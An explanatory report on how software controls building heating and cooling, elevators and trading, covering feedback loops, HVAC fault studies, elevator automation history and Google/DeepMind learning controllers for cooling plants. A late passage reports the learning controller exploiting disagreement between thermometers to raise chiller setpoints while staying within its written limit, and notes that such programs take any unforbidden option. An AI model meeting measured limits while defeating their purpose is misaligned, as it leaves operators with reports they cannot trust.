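# Software in control of buildings, elevators and financial trading: how it works, how it fails and what its record shows

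## What the three systems do and how they came to run without operators

Software runs the heating and cooling of large buildings, sends elevators to the people who call them and places many of the orders on financial markets, all without a person approving each action. In each case the software is part of a controller, a device or program that reads measurements and sends commands to equipment or to a market. Space cooling alone uses around 10% of the world's electricity, according to a 2018 International Energy Agency figure cited in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). The elevator maker Otis applied for a patent on a bank of elevators without attendants as early as 1925.

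### The control loop

A controller measures something, chooses an action, carries it out and measures again. The repeated measurement makes this a loop. Conditions have changed by then, partly because of the controller's last action, and the controller bases its next choice on the new measurement.

A simple room thermostat with a setpoint (target value) of 21 °C might switch the heating on when the air cools to 20.5 °C and off when it warms to 21.5 °C. The gap keeps the burner from switching on and off too often. Because a room warms slowly, minutes pass between switches. Bigger plants work at much the same pace. Luo and colleagues, from Google, its laboratory DeepMind and the equipment company Trane, tested a program that controlled the cooling plants of two commercial buildings in five-minute steps. Control loops are often nested, as they were here. Some of the program's commands were themselves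 setpoints, such as a water temperature that a smaller controller inside each chiller (the machine that cools the water) then worked to reach.

*Elevator Dispatching* (Peters, 2014) defines the dispatcher as the part of the control system that chooses which elevator serves which call. In a bank of elevators, the dispatcher bases this choice on which buttons people have pressed and on the position, direction and load of each car. Dispatchers commonly compare estimated arrival times, which are measured in seconds, and most systems reassign calls as new ones come in.

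A trading program reads prices and its own record of its holdings and open orders, then sends, changes or cancels an order, or waits. The fastest programs complete this loop in a tiny fraction of a second, but one that buys shares for a pension fund over a whole day may wait minutes between orders. A program's order can move the price it reads next, whereas a thermostat has no effect on the weather. Orders from other programs running their own loops can move the price too.

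### Objectives, constraints and independent checks

A simple thermostat has little more than a target. More elaborate controllers have an objective, which is a quantity the designers built the program to minimize or maximize, and constraints, which are limits the program must stay within. There may also be an independent check, which is a limit that separate equipment or software enforces whatever the program's output.

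| | Objective | Constraint | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant | Use as little energy as possible | Keep commands and later readings within set bounds | Safety checks in the building management system, which can alter a command |
| Bank of elevators | Keep waiting times short | Do not carry riders away from their destination | The safety chain, a series of contacts that cuts power and applies the brake |
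| Trading program | Make a profit, or fill a customer's order cheaply | Hold no more than a set amount of any share | Pre-trade controls that block an order; exchange rules that pause trading |

The difference between an objective and a constraint becomes clear when the two conflict. Peters describes an elevator car that could save a stop by picking up two waiting passengers at once, although they want to go in opposite directions and one would have to travel the wrong way first. Elevator designers generally forbid this, even though it would be more efficient. Without that constraint, a program built only to save stops would do it every time, because nothing else in the program accounts for people's dislike of being carried in the wrong direction.

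A constraint is weaker than it sounds, because the same program pursues the objective and enforces the limit. The cooling trials had two sorts of limit. Some applied to commands, such as a lowest and highest permitted setpoint, and the program could always obey these by discarding any command outside the range. Others applied to later readings, which the program could only predict. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that these limits would hold. They tolerated small violations and designed the program to meet the limits provided that its predictions were right. If a prediction is wrong, the constraint fails without the program detecting it.

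An independent check is meant to handle that case. In the same trials, the building management system (BMS), which already monitored and controlled the plant, examined each command and could modify it before passing it to the equipment. It did not need to use the program's predictions to do this. The more separate such a check is from the program, the more protection it gives. If one faulty thermometer feeds both, that single fault disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

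### Three degrees of delegation

Owners can hand control to software in stages. In the first, the software recommends and a person acts. For example, trading software suggests a price, and a trader decides whether to send the order. In the second, the software acts while a person watches and can step in. In the third, the software acts alone, and people learn what it did from records, alarms or complaints.

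Luo and colleagues call their program's output "recommendations", but it went to the building management system, which they had modified so that it could switch between its own rules and the program's commands. Because no engineer had to approve each command, the program was well past the stage of only recommending actions.

The middle degree also covers a wide range of arrangements, since watching only helps if the person can do something before the software acts again. A plant operator with five minutes between actions has time to read a display and think. A trader watching a program that sends hundreds of orders a second can stop the program but cannot judge each order.

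Whether this software counts as an "agent" depends on the definition, and a definition by degrees fits these systems better than a yes or no. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four properties that raise a system's agency, especially in combination: underspecification (how far it can reach a goal without being told how), directness of impact (how far its actions affect the world with no person in between), goal-directedness (how far it acts as if built to achieve a quantifiable objective) and long-term planning (how far its decisions depend on one another over time). A thermostat has a very direct impact but almost no underspecification or planning. An elevator dispatcher that searches possible assignments for the shortest waits has somewhat more of both, and a program that spreads a large order over a day has to plan across hours.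 The learning program in the cooling trials ranks highest of these, because its designers gave it an objective and left it to work out the commands from data. All of them are far narrower than the AI agents now on sale. Chan and colleagues might not count the simplest as agentic at all, since they describe factory robots as autonomous but without agency because they affect only the product in front of them. That exclusion is a little hard to square with a scale that has no cut-off. They stress that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people who build and run it.

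### From boiler attendants to thermostats

With a hand-fired boiler, the attendant controls the heat. He reads a gauge, or hears from the tenants, and shovels coal or adjusts the draught. An electric thermostat closes a circuit when the room cools, and the current can open a damper or start a burner with nobody in the boiler room. The thermostat takes over the decision of when to adjust the heat, but it does not carry coal in or ash out, so a building with one could still need an attendant.

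Employment figures fit a slow change, though they are only rough evidence. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about 144,000 stationary firemen (people who tend boilers) in 1920, 130,000 in 1950 and 93,000 in 1960. These totals include factories as well as buildings, and a switch from coal to oil or gas would have reduced the work even without thermostats. *New York Strike*, a 1935 newspaper dispatch, lists furnace engineers, elevator operators and doormen as members of the same union, which claimed 200,000 members in the city.

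### From elevator operators to push buttons

The elevator's history is much better documented. Early operators brought the car level with the floor by hand and opened and closed the doors themselves. The call button only signaled to the operator that a passenger was waiting.

An elevator that could run without an operator existed by about 1900, but according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, it suited private houses and small apartment buildings, where traffic was light. In big buildings, engineers automated the operator's tasks one by one. Automatic equipment first controlled the car's acceleration and deceleration, then brought it level with the landing, then determined where to begin slowing for a stop. In the system for which Otis engineers sought a patent in February 1925, the operator only pressed floor buttons for the passengers, worked the doors and started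 the car. The car stopped by itself wherever somebody was waiting.

Three months later the same engineers filed a version with no operator. Riders pressed the buttons, a weight sensor under the floor detected when they stepped in, and one car carried most of the traffic in quiet periods, with others brought into service as demand rose. That month they also filed a design for department stores that kept the operator. The car stopped at every floor automatically, and the operator opened the doors and announced the merchandise.

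Twenty years later, in 1945, automated elevators were still "a rarity," according to Freeman (2021) in *Working Class New York*. On September 24 of that year, 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers in New York's commercial buildings went on strike. For a week, more than one and a half million people stayed at home or milled about in the streets. Mail and railway express deliveries stopped, and the strike cost the economy an estimated $100 million. The Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945) reported that on the first day the strike crippled business in at least 1,575 office buildings, and that office workers climbed the stairs of the Empire State Building, where 72 elevators normally ran. After five days, Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides into a truce, and the arbitrator he appointed set terms that favored the strikers.

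In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, Henn (2015) more or less attributes the adoption of automatic elevators to the strike. In his account, riders had disliked driverless elevators for half a century, but the strike led building owners to demand a change, and manufacturers set about winning the public over with advertisements, recorded voices and a red stop button. The historian Lee Gray confirmed the distrust, telling Henn that people would walk into an automatic elevator, look around, and walk straight out to ask where the operator was.

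But distrust cannot account for the whole delay, because the machines of 1900 could not have handled a busy office tower. TIME's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that a new electronic system in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois, made self-service cars practical in busy offices "for the first time", at only 2½% more than the cost of installing operator-run cars. The system could favor upward trips in the morning rush and downward trips at quitting time. The Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) says that similar cars in a New Orleans office building of about 1950 were meant to save staffing costs. Within a few years, then, owners had seen what a strike could do to them and had been offered a practical alternative to operators. The surviving accounts do not separate the effect of the strike from that of the new system, and the system's price alone might have been enough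 to persuade owners.

Even then, many automatic elevators stayed at the middle degree of delegation for a time. In 1954 the *New Yorker*, quoted at length in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, wrote that operators would keep running most of the new automatic elevators until owners were convinced that tenants were brave enough to push the buttons themselves. Westinghouse had just fitted one car in a Manhattan building with taped announcements, including a request to press a floor button and instructions for what to do if the car stopped. Otis introduced its own talking system the next year.

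The operators' unions also cited safety. According to a 1953 press clipping in the Pessimists Archive, a collection of reports on past fears of new technology, a Chicago local of 4,000 operators and starters (the staff who sent cars off from the lobby) appealed directly to tenants. Its president said that an operator protected passengers, and mentioned assaults. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right that operators did more than move the car, and a button panel can't protect passengers from assault.

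The Census Bureau's count of elevator operators rose from 13,000 in 1900 to 97,000 in 1950, well after elevators that could run without them had appeared. It then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. By 2015, by Henn's rough estimate, New York had only about twenty left. Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* describes the work of James Bessen of Boston University, who examined the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census. Elevator operator was the only one whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation.

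### From trading floors to electronic exchanges

Software replaced people in two parts of financial trading, one of which was the trading floor. There, brokers and dealers agreed prices face to face, by voice and hand signal, and clerks recorded the results. Clerks also went on strike, at the New York Stock Exchange in March 1948, according to Freeman's chronology of the city. An electronic exchange replaces the floor with a computer that keeps a list of offers to buy and sell and matches them by fixed rules.

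That change removed people from the exchange's own operations, but a trader could still look at a screen and type in each order. An exchange that accepts electronic orders can take them from a program as easily as from a keyboard, and firms soon had reason to use programs, which react to a price change faster than a person can press a key. Elevator owners had to wait for riders to trust the new cars, but trading firms did not need the public's consent. The other side of a trade does not normally learn whether a person or a program sent the order.

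## How a building controls its heating, cooling and air

A household thermostat switches one burner on and off. A large office building has hundreds of fans, valves and dampers (movable flaps in the air ducts), most of which can run at any level between off and full, and some rooms may need heat while others need cooling. Engineers divide the control into layers. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and air quality. Local feedback loops each adjust one valve or fan to hold one setpoint (target value). A written set of rules, called the sequence of operations, determines the setpoints, and the building management system connects all of these parts.

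### The layers

The equipment is fairly standard. Pumps send cold water from the chillers to air handlers, which are large boxes containing a fan and coils of pipe that cool or warm the passing air. Each air handler blows air through ducts to many rooms. Near the end of the duct, a terminal unit serves one or a few rooms. It has a damper that varies the airflow and often a small reheat coil that can warm the air again.

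A sequence of operations for an air handler might start the fan at 6 a.m. on weekdays, deliver air at 13 °C in summer and 18 °C in winter, and use cool outdoor air, brought in by an economizer, before running the chiller. A local loop then adjusts the valve until the air reaches the setpoint.

Good rules are hard to write. Luo and colleagues point out that setpoints can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and that the best combination depends on the weather and the heat produced inside the building, and changes as equipment ages. Most plants therefore run on rules of thumb based on experience and basic physics. This difficulty was one reason Luo's team tried a learning controller.

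Operators use the building management system, which stores the weekly schedule, records readings, raises alarms and lets them override any command by hand.

### The feedback formula

Most local loops in industry use some form of proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, 97% of which used it. The formula is

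u = kP × e + kI × ∫ e dt + kD × de/dt

Here u is the command, such as how far to open a heating valve, and e is the error, the setpoint minus the reading. The integral ∫ e dt is the error added up over time, and de/dt is how fast the error is changing. The gains kP, kI and kD are numbers an engineer sets to determine how strongly the command responds to each term.

If a room has a setpoint of 21 °C and a reading of 19 °C, the error is 2 °C. If the proportional gain, kP, is 20% per degree and the other gains are zero, the controller opens the valve to 40%.

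In some rooms, that is not enough. Suppose it is −1 °C outside and each 1% of valve opening keeps the room half a degree warmer than outdoors. A valve at 40% then keeps the room 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature, at 19 °C. The room stays there, two degrees too cold, until the outdoor temperature changes. If the room warmed up a little, the error would shrink, the valve would close slightly and the room would cool again. The valve would have to be 44% open to hold the room at 21 °C, but the proportional term gives 0% when the error is zero.

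Raising the gain kP to 40% per degree reduces the error, but the room still settles a degree short of the setpoint, at about 19.95 °C. Åström and Murray show that raising the gain further keeps shrinking the error but can make a system oscillate and eventually become unstable.

The integral term solves this. If kI is 10% per degree-hour, where a degree-hour is one degree of error lasting one hour, six minutes at two degrees too cold add 2 percentage points to the valve opening. The term keeps growing while the room is too cold and stops changing only when the error is zero, at which point it supplies the whole 44%. *Feedback Systems* proves this without relying on the details of the room. If the command and the error both settle at constant values, the error must be zero, because otherwise the integral would still be changing.

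The derivative term reacts to the trend, so if the room is warming quickly, it starts closing the valve before the temperature reaches the setpoint. It also amplifies noise in the readings, and many engineers leave it out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of boiler and turbine controls in China's Guangdong Province in which 94.4% of controllers used only the first two terms.

The integral term has a weakness called windup. Suppose the boiler fails for four hours and the room averages four degrees below its setpoint. The integral grows by 16 degree-hours, which adds 160 percentage points to the 44 it already had. The integral term alone now comes to 204%. The valve can't open past 100%, so it stays fully open even after the boiler is working again and the room is back at 21 °C. Even if people opened the windows and held the room at 24 °C, the command would take about an hour and a half to fall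 below 100%, when the valve would start closing.

A common remedy is to take the difference between the command and how far the valve can open, and feed it back into the integral so that the total stays close to 100%.

### When the thermometer is wrong

Now suppose the thermometer reads 2 °C too low. The room is at 21 °C, but the reading is 19 °C, so the controller opens the valve further. The integral term keeps adding heat until the reading is 21 °C, when the room is at 23 °C. The operator's screen shows a setpoint of 21 °C, a reading of 21 °C and no error.

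| Controller | Thermometer | Final reading | True temperature | Valve opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | Correct | 19 °C | 19 °C | 40% |
| Proportional and integral | Correct | 21 °C | 21 °C | 44% |
| Proportional and integral | Reads 2 °C low | 21 °C | 23 °C | 48% |
| Proportional only | Reads 2 °C low | 18.8 °C | 20.8 °C | 43.6% |

The controller has worked as designed, but the room uses about 9% more heat than it should because it is 24 degrees warmer than outdoors instead of 22. The cruder controller in the last row happens to come closer to the right temperature because its own shortfall nearly cancels the thermometer's error. A better controller brings the reading closer to the setpoint, but any error in the reading still puts the room's temperature off by the same amount.

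Somebody may complain about a room at 23 °C, but a wrong reading inside an air handler can go unnoticed for much longer because the occupants stay comfortable. If the air handler's setpoint is 13 °C and its thermometer reads two degrees too high, the air actually leaves at 11 °C. In a room that needs fresh air but no cooling, the reheat coil then has to warm this air to 21 °C, a rise of ten degrees instead of eight. That takes 25% more heat, and the chiller has also cooled the air two degrees more than necessary.

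A building sometimes cools air and then reheats it, which engineers call simultaneous heating and cooling. Some of this is normal, because one air handler serves rooms with different needs. It has to supply air cold enough for the warmest room, and that air may need reheating for the others. But a leaking valve or a badly chosen setpoint can add much more, and the heating and cooling control loops will keep working against each other while each holds its own setpoint.

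### Overrides and old schedules

People also cause some of the waste. Åström and Murray describe the usual arrangement for manual control, a switch between automatic and manual. In manual, a person sets the output directly and the reading no longer affects it, which is useful during repairs or on an unusually hot day. But the feedback formula does not return the switch to automatic afterward.

An operator might force a cooling valve open on a hot afternoon after a complaint. When the weather turns cool, the valve stays open and the reheat coils warm the overcooled air, so the rooms stay comfortable and nobody has a reason to check. A fan left switched on by hand can cost even more, because it runs 168 hours a week instead of the 60 it would run on a schedule of twelve hours each weekday. A time limit on every override would prevent most of this waste.

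Schedules go out of date in much the same way. A tenant who worked late moves out, or a department starts working from home on Fridays, but the equipment keeps running on the old schedule. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a U.S. government research laboratory, lists air-conditioning that runs too long among the problems owners could find by checking periodically. It compares the typical large building to a car whose owner keeps driving with the check-engine light on (PNNL, 2017).

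### How often buildings run with faults

The largest count comes from another government laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley, and its partners. *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses records from six companies that sell fault-detection software and one owner of many buildings. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air-conditioning.) The records covered 3,660 air handlers and 53,865 terminal units, and for 90% of the buildings they ran for at least a year. The seven sources used 1,563 different names for faults, which the researchers sorted by hand into 182 categories. They then marked which faults the software had reported for each piece of equipment each day.

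On an average day, 40% of the air handlers and 30% of the terminal units had at least one reported fault. Across 317 buildings, the mean was 245 faults per building per month. A fault that lasts from March to May counts once in each month, so the mean number of new faults per month was lower.

The most common fault on air handlers was a supply air temperature that did not match its setpoint, which occurred at least once on 55% of them. Faulty room thermometers and abnormal room temperatures were each reported on 46% of terminal units. Six air-handler faults were both common and persistent, meaning that they appeared on at least 20% of units and, on those units, on at least 20% of days. One of the six was a faulty supply air thermometer, like the one in the example above.

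A day counts as faulty even if the symptom lasted an hour, and the count does not measure how serious a fault was. The software also raises false alarms. The study did not measure how often, although early results from site visits suggested that the software's reports were generally accurate. All the buildings had detection software, and an owner who pays for it may well look after a building better than most, so buildings without it could be worse. Crowe and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents the U.S. building stock.

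### How much energy is wasted

Katipamula, Underhill and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of typical operational problems and energy savings opportunities*, estimate that as much as 30% of the 19 exajoules U.S. commercial buildings consume, or about 5.7 exajoules, is excess. Much of this excess, they write, comes from an inability to run buildings efficiently. They examined control-system data from 151 buildings and found something to improve in almost every one. The problems had little to do with a building's age or size.

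Owners of 69 of the buildings acted on some or all of the findings. They made 60% of the suggested schedule changes but only 35% of the suggested changes to chilled-water systems. Savings ranged from zero to 50% of a building's total energy use, with a median of 12%.

That median is a better guide to what an owner can expect than the 30%. Crowe and colleagues cite a similar figure, 29%, from simulations by PNNL. The simulated improvements included more advanced controls as well as fault repairs, so the 29% estimates the total that better operation could save, not just the energy lost to broken equipment.

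### Why the faults last

Many of these problems go undetected because most buildings rely mainly on occupants noticing that they are too hot or too cold. When a building heats and cools the same air, its occupants stay comfortable.

Ordinary alarms do not help much either. An alarm typically goes off when a reading leaves its permitted range, so a thermometer that is off by two degrees can go years without triggering one. No single sensor measures waste, so software has to compare several readings to detect it, for example by checking whether air gets colder as it passes a cooling coil whose valve is supposed to be closed. According to Energy Code Ace's *NA7.5.12 FDD for Air Handling Units and Zone Terminal Units Acceptance*, a guide to part of California's energy code, energy management systems often miss problems in air handlers and terminal units because they lack the data and the analytical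 tools. The utility bill includes the waste but does not separate it from the effects of the month's weather and everything else in the building.

Missing alarms cannot fully explain why faults persist. Crowe and colleagues counted faults that software had reported, and many of these continued for much of the year. On terminal units with a faulty carbon dioxide sensor, the software reported the fault on more than half of all days. The researchers had no data on the reasons, but they suggest that operators may tolerate faults that seem to have little effect, or that some faults are too difficult or expensive to trace and repair. The number of faults probably matters too. By the researchers' averages, a building with 30 air handlers and 445 terminal units would have 535 reported faults a month, and earlier research had found that such software can overload operators with data.

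### Standard sequences

One remedy is to use the same rules in many buildings instead of writing new ones for each. In 2018 ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, published Guideline 36, a set of standard sequences of operation that contractors can program into a building's existing controllers.

The best-known method in Guideline 36 is "trim and respond", which can be used to control the pressure that an air handler's fan maintains in the ducts. Older sequences often hold this pressure at a fixed value, high enough for the hottest day. Under Guideline 36, each terminal unit sends a request when its room drifts from its setpoint. While there are few requests, the controller gradually lowers the pressure setpoint, which saves fan energy. When the number of requests passes a threshold, the controller raises the setpoint step by step until the rooms have enough air.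 The same method can raise the supply air temperature when no room needs cold air.

In *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues (2026) gathered results from 17 buildings where contractors had changed only the programming. HVAC energy use fell by 2% to 49%, with a median of 18%. The saving depends heavily on how bad the old rules were, and *Advanced control sequences and FDD technology* estimates that it could reach 50% where those rules were worst.

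The evidence behind the median saving is limited. Most of the 17 projects were in California, and Deshpande and colleagues did not independently check the project teams' reported savings. For five sites they had only the fans' electricity use, so those percentages may not be comparable with the rest. This may partly explain the odd result that buildings that reset only the duct pressure had a higher median saving (25%) than those that reset both pressure and temperature (19%). Deshpande and colleagues themselves point to differences between the buildings and to a modified version of the pressure method.

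*Field Demonstration of ASHRAE Guideline 36 High-Performance Sequences of Operation* (Zhou, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at two Minnesota libraries. At the smaller one, in Champlin, a contractor installed most of the sequences without a design engineer. Over the next year, adjusted for weather, electricity use rose by 2.8% and gas use by 13.7%. Those totals cover the whole building and are very uncertain, so the new controls may not have caused the increases. The building was also poorly suited to the guideline. Its reheat coils were too weak for a Minnesota winter, so the air handler had to supply air at up to 90 °F (32 °C), which defeats the purpose of the temperature reset.

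At the Central Library in St. Paul, the energy use of one return fan roughly doubled. This is very little evidence about Guideline 36, because nobody installed it there. An energy consultant thought it too complex and specified a simpler sequence, and existing mechanical faults went unrepaired throughout. Zhou and colleagues contrast both libraries with earlier California projects, which had proper engineering oversight and cut whole-building electricity use by 11–35%. So the Minnesota trial is mainly evidence about installation, but an owner has to pay for installation as well as the sequence. The full retrofit at Champlin, with new hardware, cost about $10 per square foot, compared with around $0.65 for a typical software-only upgrade in California. Zhou describes adoption as slow and uneven in *The State of ASHRAE Guideline 36*.

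Standard rules also depend on the same sensors as the rules they replace. If a faulty thermometer makes one terminal unit send requests all day, those requests push the setpoints for the whole air handler toward higher energy use. The threshold allows for a few such units but not many. Deshpande and colleagues recommend checking for faults before installing the sequences, because some faults block them altogether and others, such as drifting sensors, reduce the savings if they are widespread.

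### Software that looks for faults

Fault-detection software makes the comparisons that ordinary alarms don't. Schein, Bushby and colleagues tested two such tools for the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology and reported the results in *Results from Field Testing of Air Handling Unit and Variable Air Volume* (2003). Both tools found a wide variety of faults and seemed suitable for building into commercial controllers.

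Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2023) puts the base cost of today's products at $0.06 per square foot and the annual cost at $0.02, or $6,000 and then $2,000 a year for a building of 100,000 square feet. Earlier research that Crowe and colleagues cite found a median saving of 9% of whole-building energy, and the software pays for itself in under two years. By comparison, an inspection and tune-up of a building's systems, which the U.S. Department of Energy recommends every three to five years, saved a median of 6% across more than 1,500 buildings.

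None of that 9% comes from detection alone, because the software only recommends repairs and someone still has to make them, such as by replacing a valve. Crowe and colleagues therefore want better ways to rank faults by importance, and enough staff to deal with them. They also warn that badly calibrated sensors can prevent the software from finding more complicated faults, so routine calibration is worthwhile even in a building that has the software.

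Researchers have begun to automate some repairs too. Software can recalibrate certain temperature sensors, or retune a control loop whose valve keeps swinging open and shut, without a visit from a technician. So far this works for only some faults, and software cannot free a jammed damper. Recalibrating a sensor automatically also requires a second reading to compare it with, and if that reading is wrong, the software will copy the error into a sensor that was working properly.

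## Cooling plants run by learning systems

People write the rules for both standard sequences and fault-detection software. Engineers have also tried programs that work out a plant's setpoints from its records. The best-known began in Google's data centers, where the servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat and the cooling can never stop for long.

### From recommendations to direct control

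Around 2014, Google's engineers started using machine learning to run the company's data centers more efficiently, and researchers from DeepMind later joined them. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks (programs that learn to make predictions from examples) trained on stored readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommendations that would take the building outside its limits.

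At this stage operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. Evans and Gao reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the PUE overhead, the amount above the ideal of 1, by 15%. In a data center with a PUE of 1.20, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the PUE to 1.17 and save 2.5% of the building's electricity. Their published chart covers one typical day of testing, and elsewhere they give the cooling reduction as "up to" 40%.

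The operators then wanted the software to act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators had learned some useful practices from the software's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new version read the sensors and sent commands every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

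Google described eight safeguards. In one, the program estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the uncertain ones. The program also checks its choice against limits the operators wrote, and the data center's local control system checks the command again against its own limits. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its old rules. Google also kept the program within a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, giving up some savings for safety.

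The second check is independent of the cloud program, but it cannot catch a breach of a limit that nobody thought of, because that limit is on neither list.

Gasparik and colleagues reported that energy used per unit of cooling fell by 12% when direct control began and was down about 30% nine months later. They attribute the larger saving to the growing amount of data. All the figures from 2016 and 2018 are the company's own, and the 2018 ones compare the program with the plant's past performance, not with the old rules running in the same weeks. One operator praised the program for using winter weather to make colder water, so the season may explain part of the increase in savings.

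### How the program picks a command

Luo's team adapted the data-center program for the two commercial cooling plants mentioned earlier, and published it in enough detail to follow a single decision. It uses reinforcement learning, which means training a program to choose actions by the measured results of earlier ones. Every five minutes the program takes in 50 measurements, which the team selected from 176, and sets 12 values. These include the water temperature for each of three chillers, the flow through the pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. (A cooling tower releases the building's heat outdoors by evaporation.)

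The program first generates candidates, each a complete set of the 12 values. Without limits, even a coarse choice of settings would give about 10 million combinations. The program drops those that break a limit on commands, concentrates on small changes from the current settings and keeps at most 100,000 candidates.

Ten neural networks then predict, for each candidate, the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each restricted reading would reach in that time. All ten have the same design and learn from the same data, but each starts from different random values and receives the data in a different order. Their predictions tend to be close together for situations that are common in the data and further apart for rare ones, so the spread gives a rough measure of uncertainty.

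For a candidate a, let μE(a) be the average of the ten predictions of power use and σE(a) their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Let μc(a) and σc(a) be the same quantities for a reading with an upper limit u. The program keeps the candidate only if

μc(a) + α × σc(a) ≤ u

for every such limit. From the candidates that remain, it normally sends the one with the smallest value of

μE(a) + α × σE(a)

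The number α determines how heavily uncertainty counts against a candidate, and Luo and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose that the chilled water must not get warmer than 7 °C and that there are only three candidates, with these invented figures:

| Candidate | Predicted power | Power plus spread | Predicted warmest water | Water plus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 kW | 410 kW | 6.8 ± 0.4 °C | 7.2 °C |
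| B | 420 ± 30 kW | 450 kW | 6.5 ± 0.2 °C | 6.7 °C |
| C | 430 ± 5 kW | 435 kW | 6.4 ± 0.1 °C | 6.5 °C |

Candidate A has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted water temperature is within the limit, but the program removes it because the networks' predictions of that temperature differ too much. B has lower predicted power than C, but C's total is lower once the program adds the spread in the networks' power predictions, so the program sends C.

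About one time in twenty, the program explores instead, though it still excludes A. It subtracts the spread from the predicted power, which gives 390 kW for B and 425 kW for C, and picks at random with better odds for the lower figure. B may waste energy, but trying it gives the program data on a setting it would otherwise have avoided.

Exploration mattered because the old rules had produced poor training data. They always gave the same commands under the same conditions, so the early networks learned to predict energy use from the plant's condition and ignored the commands. Their predictions were accurate by the usual measures but useless for choosing a command. The team therefore wrote tests based on what engineers knew about the plant. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW), but less when it needs 800. The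 team deployed a new version only if it did well on these tests. For some relationships, the team had to train the networks only on data from days when the program controlled the plant, although the old rules had supplied about ten times as much data.

Luo and colleagues wrote rules by hand for one large decision, how many chillers to run, because a chiller should not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The program controlled most of the other settings.

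### Two trials on alternating days

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months, the program and the existing rules controlled each plant on alternate days, so that both were tested in similar weather. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every change of control, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

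The old rules remained the default. An operator had to flip a switch before the program's commands could take effect, and the plant went back to the old rules automatically if the program exceeded a limit by too much or produced no command. Google's team and Trane could each also turn the program off, after which only Trane could turn it on again.

The program used 13% less energy than the old rules at the mixed-use building and 9% less at the other site, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It kept readings within the limits about as often as the old rules did. Some of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder. The towers then use more power, but they send colder water back to the chillers, which need less. The old rules had held the temperature of this water at a fixed setpoint.

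Alternating days makes this much better evidence than Google's comparison with its own past. It still comes from the companies that built the system, and Luo and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials, so the program might save more at a typical plant. But the trials ran mostly in mild months, and the program saved less in hot weather and when demand was high, because there is little to adjust when machines run near full capacity. So a plant in a hot climate might save less than 9%.

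Savings also grew during at least one of the trials, which paused in August. The researchers suggest that the program had more data later in the trial, that they had fixed faults in the software, or that autumn weather made larger savings possible. They could not test these explanations separately in three months. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the work as two field experiments, not as evidence of a lasting rollout.

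The percentages also leave out the labor. Luo and colleagues found that no off-the-shelf algorithm would work without major changes, and many of those changes depended on advice from cooling engineers, much of it about the limits.

### Writing down what operators know

A facility manager can look at a plant and tell whether something is wrong, but listing in advance everything that could be wrong is much harder, and the managers at the two sites had never had to do it. With Trane's help, they came up with 59 limits on the program's commands and 24 on later readings. Some were simple, but one temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some measured live and others that a manager might change.

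The list of limits contained mistakes. Sometimes the limits conflicted, so no candidate command satisfied them all and the program had nothing to send. The team had to work out which limits clashed and ask Trane which ones the plant needed. When the researchers compared the program's choices with those of the old rules, they found that the old rules had taken actions forbidden to the program. The old rules had also broken some of the limits on readings, which the team had set too tight. Nobody had noticed this before because the old rules had never been checked against a written list.

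All of these mistakes made the limits too strict. Such mistakes are fairly easy to find, because the program stops or does worse than the rules it replaced. A missing limit has no such symptom, because it only gives the program more options. If one of them saves energy in a way the manager would have forbidden, the program may well choose it.

Disagreement between sensors caused another difficulty. Each chiller had its own thermometer, and the team used another, in a shared pipe, to check the temperature limits. At one point the chiller thermometers read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so a chiller set to 45 °F produced water that measured 43 °F in the pipe. The maximum allowed there was 45 °F. The program learned from the data that it could save energy by setting the chiller to 47 °F and still stay within the limit.

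Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the thermometer in the pipe was the accurate one. But technicians recalibrate sensors from time to time. If they corrected the chiller thermometers overnight, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, two degrees over the limit, until the program learned from new data or someone stepped in. The program retrained every day to keep up with changes like this, but it collected only about 300 readings of the plant a day.

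### Planning with a model of the building

Model predictive control is a more established alternative. The controller uses a mathematical model of the building to predict how temperatures will respond, plans its actions for the next several hours and carries out only the first step. Then it measures again and makes a new plan.

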